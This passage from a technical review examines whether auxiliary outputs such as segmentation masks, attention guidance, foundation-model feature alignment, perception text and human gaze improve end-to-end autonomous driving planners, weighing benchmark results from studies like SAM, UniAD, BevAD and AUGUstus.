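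In *Learning End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Guided Auxiliary Supervision*, Mehta, Subramanian and Subramanian (2018) trained a network to predict its auxiliary outputs, but these were short descriptions instead of a mask. Thirteen of the outputs were affordances, quantities that matter for choosing an action, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or how much of the car is in the opposite lane. The other eight were simple actions such as "slow down" and "turn left". The driving head received these predictions together with the image features.

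The loss weighted the affordances at 0.1 and the actions at 0.2. On 10,000 held-out frames from the CARLA simulator, the network had a lower control error than the same network with both weights set to zero, and it learnt faster. The study reports these results only as a curve and gives no closed-loop driving scores. Mehta and colleagues derived the action labels by applying fixed rules to the recorded steering, throttle and brake. The action labels therefore add no information to those recordings, so any benefit from them must come from making the task easier to learn.

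### Giving each task its own attention

A shared encoder has to produce features that work for every head. *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2021) loosens this constraint by adding a small attention module for each task. The module learns which feature channels and positions to emphasise, and adds the result to the shared features. Training doesn't specify where the module should attend, so this isn't attention guidance.

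Their network has four tasks, with the loss

$$L = \lambda_{c}L_{\text{control}} + \lambda_{t}L_{\text{traffic light}} + \lambda_{s}L_{\text{seg}} + \lambda_{d}L_{\text{depth}}$$

Segmentation and depth need fine detail, so they have attention modules at all four stages of the encoder. Control and traffic-light classification have one module each, after the last stage. Ishihara and colleagues chose the λ values by trial, based on validation error.

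Training took place in CARLA's Town01 and testing in Town02. The comparison included CILRS, an established driving network without segmentation, and MT, an earlier multi-task network that learns first to segment and then to drive. A drive on the NoCrash benchmark succeeds if the car reaches its destination without a serious collision.

| Network | Success, empty roads (%) | Success, regular traffic (%) |
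|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 57 ± 11 | 44 ± 11 |
| MT | 66 ± 14 | 50 ± 10 |
| Four tasks trained together | 76 ± 11 | 62 ± 13 |
| Four tasks with attention modules | 90 ± 12 | 69 ± 11 |

Ishihara and colleagues trained each network three times from scratch, except MT, which they trained twice. The spread in their results therefore includes random variation between training runs, unlike the spread across the three seeds in the CIL++ study. Adding the side tasks raised success on empty roads by 19 points, or about 2.1 standard errors. Adding the attention modules raised it by another 14 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, so their benefit is less certain.

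Results at traffic lights were mixed. In regular traffic in the new town, the attention modules lowered the share of lights the car crossed on red from 7.1 to 5.1 per cent. In dense traffic, the share rose from 12.8 to 16.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.1.

### The objection from Squeeze-and-Mimic

*SAM* (2019), which introduced Squeeze-and-Mimic networks, argues that segmentation and driving require different information. A segmentation head must trace the exact outline of a lorry 80 metres away to reduce its error, while steering and braking require only the information that something large is ahead. Multi-task training therefore encourages the encoder to keep details that are useless for driving.

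The remedy is to let a network that learns only to drive decide what to keep from the annotations. It has two stages:

1. A squeeze network learns to drive from the true segmentation, three "stop intentions", the car's speed and a navigation command. The stop intentions are numbers between 0 and 1 for how urgently the car should brake for a vehicle, a pedestrian or a red light. The squeeze network never receives the camera image, so its features can't depend on shadows or textures.
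2. A mimic network learns to drive from the camera image, the speed and the command. It also learns to reproduce the squeeze network's features for the same moment.

If $z_{\text{seg}}$ and $z_{\text{stop}}$ are the squeeze network's features and the versions with hats are the mimic network's, the loss is:

$$L = L_{\text{control}} + \lambda_1\lVert\hat z_{\text{seg}}-z_{\text{seg}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\lVert\hat z_{\text{stop}}-z_{\text{stop}}\rVert_2^2$$

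The segmentation features are 512 numbers, whereas a mask assigns a class to each of 17,600 pixels. The mimic network uses features that already suit driving instead of outputting a readable mask.

### How much does the useless detail cost?

*SAM* tested the objection by training several networks with comparable encoders on the same ten hours of driving in Town01. The first two columns below give average success on NoCrash. The third comes from a stricter test in both towns, which also counts a drive as failed if the car runs a red light or enters the opposite lane or the pavement.

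| Use of the annotations | New town (%) | Training town (%) | Stricter test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 64.0 | 14 |
| None, one larger encoder | 36.2 | 65.7 | 17 |
| Predict them, then drive from the predictions | 48.2 | 64.7 | 8 |
| Copy the features of a segmentation network and a stop-intention network | 53.7 | 73.0 | 15 |
| Multi-task training | 55.7 | 75.8 | 33 |
| Squeeze-and-Mimic | 62.5 | 80.7 | 47 |

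Multi-task training raised success in the new town by 24 points over the same design without annotations, and Squeeze-and-Mimic added another seven. If useless detail explains those seven points, the harm it does is much smaller than the gain from the annotations. CIL++ gained 38 points from the attention loss with the same pair of towns. Because multi-task training gained 24 points without any penalty on attention, it is more plausible that better features explain much of the CIL++ gain. However, the stop intentions contributed to the 24 points, and the two studies used different networks.

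The seven-point gap is not spread evenly. In the new town with familiar weather, the two methods did equally well on empty roads:

| Traffic | Multi-task (%) | Squeeze-and-Mimic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 91 | 92 |
| Regular | 62 | 74 |
| Dense | 17 | 29 |

Success on empty roads depends mostly on following the lane and taking the turns, so useless detail did not prevent either. Under the stricter rules, however, multi-task training had a success rate of only 17 per cent on empty roads, compared with 46 per cent for Squeeze-and-Mimic. The multi-task network was reaching its destination while breaking rules that NoCrash ignores. The results don't separate running red lights from leaving the lane, so they can't show whether its lane keeping was worse.

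The choice of loss weights could account for much of the difference between the two methods. Averaged over both towns, Squeeze-and-Mimic had a success rate of 72 per cent with both weights at their chosen value of 0.03. Doubling $\lambda_1$ reduced this to 67 per cent and doubling $\lambda_2$ reduced it to 68, close to the 66 per cent for multi-task training. *SAM* does not report a similar search for the multi-task network, which might have scored higher with different weights. The repeated tests also varied only the simulator's traffic, not the training.

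The networks without annotations were also weak baselines. CILRS, which lacks segmentation too, averages 47 per cent over the same new-town conditions, compared with 31.7 and 36.2 for the two in the table. Against CILRS, multi-task training gains about eight points instead of 24. But the CILRS score comes from the best of five training runs, and CILRS scored lower when Ishihara and colleagues retrained it, so eight points may understate the gain.

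Multi-task networks also vary widely in quality. The original MT averaged 36 per cent over the full benchmark, compared with 60 for CILRS, while the multi-task network built for the Squeeze-and-Mimic comparison reached 66. A weak result for one multi-task network is therefore poor evidence against the method.

### What segmentation contributed without the stop intentions

*SAM* also trained the mimic network with segmentation alone and with stop intentions alone. In the new town, the success rate was 31.7 per cent with neither, 46.0 with stop intentions, 49.2 with segmentation and 62.5 with both. In the training town, segmentation raised it from 64.0 to 69.0 per cent. The mask therefore helped more where the buildings and streets were unfamiliar, as one would expect if it made the network rely less on its surroundings.

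In familiar weather, segmentation raised the success rate on the new town's empty roads from 65 to 93 per cent. In dense traffic the rate barely changed, at 8 per cent with segmentation and 9 per cent without. A segmentation mask marks where a pedestrian is but does not indicate whether the car has to stop.

None of this isolates lane segmentation, because the labels had six classes, one of which combined lane markings with pavements. The mask could show where the road surface ended or where a line ran, but its class labels could not distinguish a lane marking from a kerb.

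The squeeze network gives a rough upper limit on how well the method can perform. When it received the true annotations during the test, it succeeded in 78 per cent of drives, only six points more than the mimic network. It succeeded in 40 per cent of drives in the new town's dense traffic. Better segmentation from the camera could not have prevented most of those failures, because the network already had perfect segmentation.

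### Teachers with a view from above

Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar (2023), in *Coaching a Teachable Student*, found a similar limit with a more detailed teacher. Their teacher network drives from an overhead map on which the simulator marks the true positions of roads, lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. They tested it on Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes with dense traffic.

| Information in the teacher's view | Driving score |
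|---|---|
| Basic view from above | 24.08 |
| With recent history and the desired route | 52.81 |
| With forecasts of other road users' motion | 65.73 |
| With likely infractions highlighted | 73.30 |

CARLA's own rule-based expert scored 71.96. With the basic view, the teacher drove badly even though it had no perception errors. How well it drove depended heavily on which readable information it received, and the additions that helped described what was about to happen and where the car should go.

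The student drives using three cameras. An alignment module rearranges its image features into the teacher's top-down view so that the two sets of features can be compared position by position during training. Segmentation heads at several points in the student add another loss.

Training the student to match features from the teacher's last few layers raised its driving score from 44.10 to 49.69. The improved teacher raised it to 55.55, and a schedule that softened the hardest training targets raised it to 58.36. In a separate evaluation of distillation methods, Zhang and colleagues compare 44.10 directly with 55.55, but about half of that gain came from the better teacher. They did not train a version without the segmentation heads, so the heads' contribution is unknown.

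TransFuser (2022), which researchers were still using for comparisons in 2026, uses transformers to combine a camera image with laser-scanner data and learns by imitation to output a path. It is also trained on auxiliary predictions, including a segmented view from above. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, TransFuser had a driving score of 46.20, with 83.61 per cent route completion and an infraction score of 0.57. Their camera-only student had lower route completion, 78.79 per cent, but a better infraction score, 0.77. Both networks had auxiliary segmentation, so the difference must come from something else.

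### Steering as the side task

If lane masks help a network steer, steering labels might also help a network find the road. Maanpää, Melekhov and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging Road Area Semantic Segmentation with Auxiliary Steering Task* (2022) because steering angles take almost no effort to record, whereas people have to draw masks by hand. They had about 17,000 street images with masks and 990,000 frames with steering angles, many from snowy or gravel roads, but no image had both labels. Each training batch mixed the two collections, and each image contributed only the losses for which it had labels.

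They measured the overlap between the predicted and true road areas as a percentage of their union. They compared the result with that of a network that had the same structure and adaptation to the new roads but no steering loss.

| Encoder | Validation, without and with steering (%) | Test, without and with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 89.04, 90.44 | 89.71, 89.79 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.11, 88.92 | 87.70, 90.61 |

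The gains are small and uneven. Each set had only 100 images, and Maanpää and colleagues note that one badly segmented image can change the result by almost a percentage point. Still, all four changes are in the same direction, which suggests the two tasks share some useful features.

In their early experiments, the layer that produced the steering angle did not match the road area well when trained only on the steering loss, so they had to add a segmentation loss to that layer as well. A network can therefore predict steering from features that don't form a clear picture of the road.

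### Reading the decoded lane

A segmentation head gives an engineer a starting point for diagnosing driving mistakes. If the car drifts out of the bend and the decoded lane is also wrong, the encoder may have missed the marking. If the decoded lane is right, the fault more likely lies in the driving head. Similarly, when the car runs a red light, a traffic-light output helps the engineer check whether the network misclassified the light as green or classified it correctly but failed to stop. Ishihara and colleagues gave this as one reason for their side tasks.

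But a correct decoded lane doesn't prove that the driving head used it. Suppose the encoder has one feature for the curve of the marking, $h_1$, and another for the curve of the lorry's side, $h_2$. The segmentation head uses only $h_1$. The driving head computes

$$\hat y = -0.20\,(a\,h_1 + b\,h_2)$$

In the recordings the lorry follows the bend, so both features equal 1 and any a and b that sum to 1 give the correct steering. Training could end with a = 0 and b = 1. The mask would then be perfect and the driving loss zero, but changing $h_1$ would have no effect on the steering. If the lorry drifted so that its side looked straight, $h_2$ would fall to 0 and the car would stop turning, while the mask still showed the bend. This problem did not appear in the earlier example with two weights because its driving head was fixed and could not learn to ignore the marking.

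A wrong mask also doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the lane's position, because the encoder may represent it in a form that the driving head can use but the segmentation head can't.

The saliency maps in *SAM* suggest that a network may learn to predict segmentation without using it to steer. In a few example images from the new town, the multi-task network's map highlighted sky and buildings, even though its training included segmentation. The Squeeze-and-Mimic network's map concentrated more on the road and pavement. This evidence is weak because the examples were hand-picked and saliency maps may not accurately show what a network relies on.

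Changing the connections between the heads can help tie the steering to the predicted outputs. Mehta and colleagues fed the predicted affordances into the driving head, which can then use them, but it also receives the image features. A stricter design gives the driving head the predicted segmentation and stop intentions but no image features, so all its information about the scene comes from outputs that a person can inspect. In the Squeeze-and-Mimic comparison, that design had a success rate of 48.2 per cent in the new town, compared with 55.7 per cent for multi-task training. On the stricter test, it had 8 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for multi-task training. Even with this design, the driving head could steer by the vehicles in the mask without using the lane. To find out whether the lane affects the steering, an engineer has to change the lane in the mask and measure the steering.

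## Do the planners of 2025 and 2026 still gain from readable outputs?

The multi-task networks of 2016 to 2023 usually drove better when they also learned segmentation. Newer planners can use features from much larger image networks, so segmentation labels may add less.

### How UniAD passes the map to the planner

UniAD makes more use of its readable outputs than a network with separate heads does, because its later stages build on its earlier ones. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, arranged it as follows:

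1. The network combines the camera images into a grid of features that represents the scene from above.
2. A tracking module and a mapping module collect information from the grid into "queries". Each query is a list of numbers that stands for one thing, such as a lorry or a lane divider. The network can decode the queries into readable boxes and a segmented map.
3. A motion module combines the object queries with the map queries and forecasts where each road user may go, including the car itself.
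4. An occupancy module predicts which cells of the grid other road users will fill.
5. The planner combines the car's own query with a command such as "turn left", collects more information from the grid, and outputs a path. A final calculation moves the path away from cells that the occupancy module expects to be full.

The planner therefore receives queries, not the drawn map. Hu and colleagues preferred queries to boxes because a query draws on a wider area, which reduces the effect of earlier errors. Lane information can reach the planner only through the car's own query or the shared grid, so a correct map doesn't prove that the planner used the lanes.

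The final calculation doesn't use the lanes either. It sums two penalties, one for leaving the original path and one for coming close to occupied cells. With a width setting of one metre, an occupied cell adds 0.24 when the path passes one metre away and 0.05 at two metres. In the bend, this pushes the path away from the lorry, with no penalty for crossing a lane line.

According to the supplement to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, UniAD predicts a map because detailed maps make planning more accurate but are expensive to build and go out of date.

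Hu and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of UniAD to measure what each contributed. They concluded that planning benefits more from well-coordinated tasks than from separate models or simple multi-task training. However, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) points out that UniAD's study of its perception modules used open-loop evaluation on nuScenes. UniAD's low open-loop error did not carry over to closed-loop driving in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so the ablations are weak evidence that predicting a map makes a car drive better.

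*AutoE2E* (2026), a planner that learns to reconstruct its route as a side task, also leaves open whether readable outputs improve planning. Its developers state that their results do not show that the map and route improved planning. The test scenes differ from the validation scenes and have no map or route, and the developers did not run a camera-only version on the validation scenes.

### Dropping the map in closed loop

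Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* They built BevAD, a planner that also uses a bird's-eye-view feature grid, and evaluated it in closed loop on Bench2Drive. They kept object detection as an auxiliary task but dropped the others, which in related planners include mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy. In their first tests, the dropped tasks slowed the system down without demonstrably improving its driving.

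The BevAD paper gives no figures for those first tests. In its starting design, the planner works independently of the auxiliary tasks, so a mapping task could help only by improving the shared grid. The finding therefore applies less directly to UniAD, where the map queries feed into later stages. Because BevAD always learned object detection, its results don't show that a planner can do without perception labels altogether.

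BevAD's planner could originally attend to all 10,000 cells of a 100 by 100 grid. Holtz and colleagues blocked the left and right fifths of the grid, then merged the remaining cells into larger patches.

| What the planner can attend to | Size | Driving score | Success (%) | Open-loop error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 100 × 100 | 66.86 | 36.36 | 1.45 |
| Side strips blocked during the test only | 100 × 60 | 71.79 | 41.37 | 1.45 |
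| Side strips blocked in training and test | 100 × 60 | 72.40 | 41.97 | 1.53 |
| Also merged into 2 × 2 patches | 50 × 30 | 74.98 | 48.18 | 1.43 |
| Also merged into 4 × 4 patches | 25 × 15 | 82.62 | 57.43 | 1.43 |
| Also merged into 5 × 5 patches | 20 × 12 | 66.44 | 40.91 | 1.73 |

The second row helps answer whether guidance works by improving a network's features or by changing where it attends, which the attention loss in CIL++ left open. Blocking the strips only during testing changes none of the network's weights, yet it produced almost 90 per cent of the gain in driving score that came from blocking them in both training and testing. Most of that gain in BevAD therefore came from removing information at the sides.

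Holtz and colleagues also tried masks that followed the output of a map segmentation network, and found no significant difference from the fixed strips. This suggests that a rough restriction can be enough, as an average mask might have been for Robinet's networks. However, BevAD's mask blocks attention completely, while Robinet's penalty only discourages it. The fixed strips also suit CARLA's maps, and Holtz and colleagues warn that the method may not extend to fast motorway driving, where a planner needs to see far ahead.

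They suspect that the unrestricted planner had memorised landmarks. In their example pictures, its attention peaks sharply on distant or hidden parts of the scene. In one, it attends strongly to a traffic light, but the car still runs the red light. The open-loop error hardly changed while the success rate rose by 21 points, so a test on recorded driving would not have revealed the problem.

The effect was smaller on real recordings. On NAVSIM, BevAD scored 86.6 on PDMS, the older version of EPDMS. It scored 85.9 without the blocked strips and 85.6 without the merged patches. UniAD scored 83.4, although it also learned mapping and occupancy.

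The final version of BevAD learned only object detection and planning, and reached a driving score of 88.11 and a success rate of 72.73 per cent on Bench2Drive. Other planners in the comparison also had map labels, and their driving scores ranged from 42.35 to 86.87. The amount of driving data also matters, since BevAD scored 80.63 with the same labels but fewer training routes. TF++, a successor to TransFuser, scored higher than this smaller-data version, at 84.21. It learned from the same simulated expert with object, map, segmentation and depth labels, but it also has a laser scanner, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels.

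BevAD still sometimes ignores a command to change lane and takes the wrong exit on a multi-lane road. Holtz and colleagues blame a weak navigation signal rather than poor recognition of the lanes, and suggest giving the planner target points to steer towards.

### Learning from a foundation model instead of labels

A "perception-free" planner still uses cameras, but its training includes no labels for objects or segmentation. Such labels are one way to teach a planner about the scene. Another is to copy the features of a vision foundation model, a large image network that others have pre-trained on broad data. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* compares the two, using a method called ViRA that works as follows:

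1. During training, the same camera images go through the planner's encoder and through a foundation model whose weights stay fixed.
2. Small projection layers convert both sets of features to the same format.
3. For each image patch, ViRA computes which other patches it resembles, first from the foundation model's features and then from the planner's. A loss penalises the difference.
4. ViRA reduces each whole scene to a single list of numbers. A second loss rewards the planner when its list matches the foundation model's list for the same scene better than the lists for other scenes in the batch.
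5. After training, the engineer removes the foundation model and the projection layers.

If $Q^s$ and $Q^t$ are projections of the planner's and the foundation model's features, and $K^t$ is a second projection of the foundation model's features, the loss in the third step is:

$$L_{\text{spatial}} = D_{\text{KL}}(A^t\,\|\,A^s), \qquad A^s=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^s (K^t)^\top}{0.07}\right), \qquad A^t=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^t (K^t)^\top}{0.07}\right)$$

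Suppose the foundation model gives the near part of the lane marking a similarity of 0.14 to the far part, 0.07 to the side of the lorry and 0 to the sky. Dividing by 0.07 and applying softmax gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the planner's features swap the first two, so that the near marking resembles the lorry more than the rest of the line, the loss is

$$0.665\ln\frac{0.665}{0.245}+0.245\ln\frac{0.245}{0.665}\approx 0.42$$

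Training then changes the planner's features to group the two parts of the marking together. The full loss is the planner's usual training loss plus this spatial loss and a tenth of the whole-scene loss.

ViRA uses its attention weights only to compute the loss, whereas the attention weights in CIL++ help compute the steering. ViRA therefore improves the planner's features without specifying where the planner should attend while driving.

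### What happened when TransFuser lost its labels

The main comparison uses a camera-only TransFuser on NAVSIM's navtest split. TransFuser normally learns to detect other road users and to segment a view from above into seven classes, including the lane centreline. The study trained it with and without these two auxiliary tasks, and with five foundation models. The last column gives the average overlap between the predicted and true classes for the networks that learned segmentation.

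| Foundation model | EPDMS with auxiliary tasks | EPDMS without | Segmentation overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 82.6 | 36.4 |
| Untrained, random weights | 82.0 | 80.1 | 30.7 |
| SAM3 (segmentation) | 89.0 | 86.4 | 36.9 |
| DA3 (depth) | 89.1 | 87.2 | 38.6 |
| VGGT (3D geometry) | 89.3 | 87.6 | 38.6 |
| DVGT (3D geometry for driving) | 89.0 | 88.2 | 39.1 |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 39.4 |

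Without a foundation model, removing the auxiliary tasks lowered TransFuser's score by only one point. Adding a foundation model raised scores by 3.8 to 6.5 points. The detection and segmentation labels therefore contributed much less knowledge than the foundation models did. The foundation models' benefit is unlikely to have come merely from having an extra loss, because copying meaningless features in the random-weight test lowered the score.

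TransFuser's own segmentation was also poor, which may partly explain why it added so little. The predicted centreline overlapped the true one by 23.6 per cent. Overlap is a harsh measure for thin lines, since a line that is off by its own width scores zero, but an engineer still could not rely on this output to diagnose a lane error. Alignment with DINOv3 raised the overlap to 29.8 per cent.

When DVGT guided the training with auxiliary tasks, TransFuser's main score rose by 5.4 points. About four of those points came from staying on the drivable area more often, in 94.1 per cent of scenes, up from 89.6. Lane keeping rose from 95.9 to 96.8, which added only about a tenth of a point.

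### Segmentation as insurance

The auxiliary tasks mainly compensated for less effective foundation models, according to the study. All five models led to almost the same score when the planner was trained with these tasks. Removing the tasks hardly changed the best score but lowered the worst from 88.8 to 86.4. An engineer who doesn't know which foundation model will suit a planner could therefore keep the segmentation labels in case the chosen model is a poor fit.

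Although SAM3 is itself a segmentation model, it was the least helpful of the five for TransFuser without auxiliary tasks. A model that segments photographs well is therefore not necessarily a good substitute for segmentation labels from the road.

The average scores support dropping the labels less than the best scores do. Across the five foundation models, TransFuser averaged 89.0 with the auxiliary tasks and 87.7 without them. This 1.3-point gap is slightly larger than the one-point gap without a foundation model, so alignment did not generally make the labels redundant. TransFuser scored higher without the labels only with DINOv3, by 0.3 points.

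The study reports one result for each combination, with no repeated training runs or error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.2 with auxiliary tasks and 1.0 without, a difference that is harder to dismiss. But a planner trained without auxiliary tasks may vary more from one run to the next, whichever foundation model it copies. In that case the labels would protect against an unlucky training run rather than a poor choice of model. Training several networks with the same foundation model would distinguish the two explanations.

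The DINOv3 result is also odd because the overall score rose from 88.8 to 89.1 without auxiliary tasks, while the share of scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area fell from 94.4 to 90.9 per cent. A scene scores zero if the car leaves that area. Putting the average sub-scores into the EPDMS formula only approximates the overall score, because the benchmark scores each scene before averaging. Still, the approximation is within two points of the reported score for 12 of the 14 TransFuser networks. The exceptions are the DINOv3 and DVGT networks without auxiliary tasks, for which it gives 85.1 instead of 89.1 and 84.5 instead of 88.2, respectively.

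Failures that occur in the same scenes or a misprint could explain part of this gap. If the two overall scores are too high, auxiliary tasks helped with all five foundation models, and removing them lowered the best score.

### The 92.3-point planner

The study then applied its findings to DiffusionDrive, a planner that starts from noisy candidate paths and refines them step by step. With the auxiliary tasks, DiffusionDrive scored between 91.3 and 91.9 across the five foundation models. With DINOv3 and no auxiliary tasks, it scored 92.3, which the study reports as 1.9 points above the best recent planner.

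A strong planner can evidently do without segmentation labels on this benchmark. Its lead over other planners is less certain, because the comparison probably mixes two versions of the score. The 92.3-point planner has a progress score of 98.2, whereas its rivals have between 86.6 and 91.1. The human driver's progress score also differs between sources, at 97.8 in this study and 87.4 in a table in *AUGUstus* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Progress makes up 5/16 of the weighted average, so the progress gap to the closest rival accounts for about 2.3 points, which is more than the whole lead.

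The same problem affects the reported gain of 7.4 points for DiffusionDrive with its auxiliary tasks in place. The study scores the unaligned version at 84.5, while Ye and colleagues list DiffusionDrive at 84.7 without the filter for human violations and 88.2 with it. If the study took its baseline from the unfiltered version, the real gain is closer to four points. The TransFuser comparisons don't have this problem, since progress is about 98 in every row.

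For Rap\*, a perception-free planner that scores a fixed list of candidate paths, alignment raised EPDMS from 72.8 to between 79.4 and 84.9. Rap\* is a simplified version of a published planner, with a different backbone and without the original data augmentation, so part of the gain may make up for what the simplification removed. Rap\* also ran faster when it was trained to copy a foundation model than when it had to run one in the car. It scored 83.7 at 20 milliseconds per frame after copying DVGT, and 83.8 at 65 milliseconds with DINOv3 as its encoder.

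The study also tested the planners in closed loop on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from photographs. The HUGSIM score, which ranges from 0 to 100, multiplies route completion by ratings for safety and comfort.

| Planner | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, with auxiliary tasks | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| DiffusionDrive, with auxiliary tasks | 22.2 | 28.6 |
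| Rap\*, perception-free | 7.3 | 10.3 |

All three improved, though none drove well. Rap\* did much worse than the other two here, despite having the highest score on NAVSIM's harder split, navhard, both before and after alignment. Its poor result may have more to do with how it chooses a path than with its lack of labels. The study gives no HUGSIM results for TransFuser or DiffusionDrive without auxiliary tasks, so the evidence for dropping the labels comes only from recorded scenes.

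### Perception answers in a language model

For planners built on a language model that also takes images, a readable output can be a sentence or a list. AUGUstus, which Ye and colleagues built on a language model with two billion parameters, learns to produce both a path and a short text about the scene. It outputs the path first and can draw on it when writing the text. Since the path doesn't depend on the text output, the car can skip the text when it drives.

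The text therefore has the same role as a mask branch that the engineer removes after training. It can improve the path only by changing the weights that both outputs share. Ye and colleagues also tried having the network write the text before it plans. The score on PDMS, NAVSIM's older measure, was 90.6 either way, but the time per frame rose from 74 milliseconds to about 4.6 seconds. The benefit of the text evidently came from training on it rather than from reading it at run time.

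They also compared several kinds of text, using the same scenes and recorded paths.

| Text in training | What it contains | PDMS | On drivable area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.2 | 96.8 |
| Short prediction | Compressed code for the prediction | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| Reasoning | Road users, their future positions and the car's manoeuvre | 89.6 | 96.9 |
| Planning | The car's own manoeuvre | 90.1 | 97.4 |
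| Perception | Type and box of each relevant road user | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| Perception and prediction | Boxes, then future positions | 90.3 | 97.6 |
| Prediction | Each box with a rough future position | 90.6 | 97.9 |

A prediction answer for the lorry would give its box and a label, such as "near, right", for where it will be within the next four seconds. Ye and colleagues conclude that future positions are the most useful information. This is plausible, and it fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose teacher networks drove much better when given forecasts of other road users' motion.

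The evidence for this conclusion is thin, however. Perception answers alone brought 1.1 of the 1.4 points, so most of the benefit came without any forecast. The "perception and prediction" text has nearly the same content as the "prediction" text but scores 0.3 points lower, the same as the gap between perception and prediction. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower score to extra words that add no information, but they report only one run for each text, so it could equally be variation between training runs.

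None of these texts mentions a lane marking or the edge of the road, so the experiment doesn't show what a description of the lanes would add. Even so, the largest improvement was in staying on the drivable area, which suggests that the texts improved the network's features in general.

Later training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good outcomes, had a larger effect on the score than the text did. It raised PDMS from 90.6 to 94.6 when it covered both the path and the text, and to 92.6 when it covered only the path. The first stage of this training used the benchmark's own score as the reward. On NAVSIM v2, AUGUstus scored 90.7 with the filter for human violations and 87.1 without it.

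Ye and colleagues also publish attention pictures. In one scene, the version trained with text places 46 per cent of the relevant attention inside the box of a nearby hazard, while the version trained without text places none there. In other scenes, the version without text attends mostly to the vehicle ahead, while the version with text also attends to pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in the next lane. These pictures are illustrations, since Ye and colleagues chose the scenes and give no average over the test set. They also did not test whether changing the attention changes the path.

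### What developers say and what they have measured

In 2023, Hu and colleagues named Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA as companies whose products attach several task heads to one shared network. This outside description of the products' design doesn't show whether the readable outputs improved the driving. NVIDIA's own PilotNet results don't isolate the effect of its lane-boundary output either.

More recent first-hand accounts come from Mercedes-Benz, where several of BevAD's developers work, and from the Chinese car maker XPeng, which developed AUGUstus with two universities. The Mercedes-Benz team said that mapping did not help in early tests, but published no figures for them. It did measure closed-loop scores for restricted attention, though in a simulator.

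XPeng's team states that planners that underuse a language model's understanding produce "unsafe and unexplainable actions". In its NAVSIM comparison, training with text raised the share of scenes without an at-fault collision from 98.8 to 99.0 per cent, which slightly supports the claim about safety. The team did not measure whether the text explains the path correctly.

XPeng also compared AUGUstus with two other designs on 1,000 kilometres of its own driving data. The other designs did 15 and 18 per cent worse on safety, though one complied slightly better with traffic rules. The company published these relative figures without the underlying counts. The designs also differ in how they generate a path, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. In a preliminary road test in Guangzhou, AUGUstus produced 12 paths per second with the text switched off.

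## Can human gaze, or no labels at all, guide attention as well as segmentation does?

A segmentation mask reflects its designer's judgement about which pixels matter. Other ways of guiding attention avoid a fixed list of classes. Some use records of where people look, and others, such as ViRA, which takes its target from a vision foundation model, need no region labels.

### From eye tracker to heatmap

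Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019), in *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, recorded 2.7 hours of gaze while people drove in CARLA wearing a virtual-reality headset. An eye tracker in the headset located the point in the simulated town that the driver was looking at, 25 times a second. The drivers could turn their heads, but the driving network's camera is fixed to the roof of the car. The researchers therefore projected each point into that camera's image. For a point X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead, the horizontal pixel position is

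$$x = \frac{W}{2} + f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where W is the width of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. An image 300 pixels wide with a 60-degree view has an f of about 260. If the driver in the bend looks at a part of the lorry 3 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead, x is 150 + 78 = 228.

Makrigiorgos and colleagues made each heatmap from the 25 gaze points in the second around a frame. They placed a Gaussian on each point, kept the highest value at every pixel, and scaled the map to sum to one. Keeping the highest value discards most of the information about how long the driver looked at each spot. If 20 points fall on one spot on a lorry and five on one spot on a lane marking, the two peaks are equally high. Adding the Gaussians would have made the lorry's peak four times as high as the lane marking's.

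A self-driving car has no human driver whose gaze can be tracked, so a separate network learns to predict the gaze heatmap from the camera images. This network also receives the navigation command, because a driver who is about to turn left probably looks left more often. The predicted heatmap can be used to darken the image outside the gaze area, to select areas to process in more detail, or to replace the mask in an attention loss.

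Makrigiorgos and colleagues used the map to darken the image. A network with separate branches for the original and darkened images had 25.5 per cent lower control error than a network given only the original. They tried an average gaze map only in a single-branch network, so some of the gain may come from the second branch. In *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention* (2019), Xia, Kim and colleagues predicted the car's speed one second ahead from a blurred dashcam frame and two sharp crops of it, positioned using predicted gaze. The mean error was 9.6 km/h without crops, 11.2 with random crops, 9.4 with central crops and 9.1 with crops at the two highest points of the gaze map. Sampling crop positions with probability proportional to the map lowered the error to 8.5. Gaze guidance helped more when the driver had to react to pedestrians. Both studies were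 open-loop.

Gaze data can also omit things that a driver uses. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees of the visual field, as Xia and colleagues point out. A driver may follow the lane marking in peripheral vision while looking at the lorry. The heatmap would then leave out the marking, and an attention loss based on it would train the network to neglect the marking.

### The same gaze, used in two ways

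A robotics experiment suggests that the way a network receives gaze information matters a great deal. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, recorded the gaze of people who were remotely controlling a two-armed robot. They then trained the same network to do six tasks, such as stacking bowls, in three ways:

| Use of gaze | Mean success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3 |
| Attention loss in training only | 33.3 |
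| Crosshair drawn on the image, in training and use | 56.0 |

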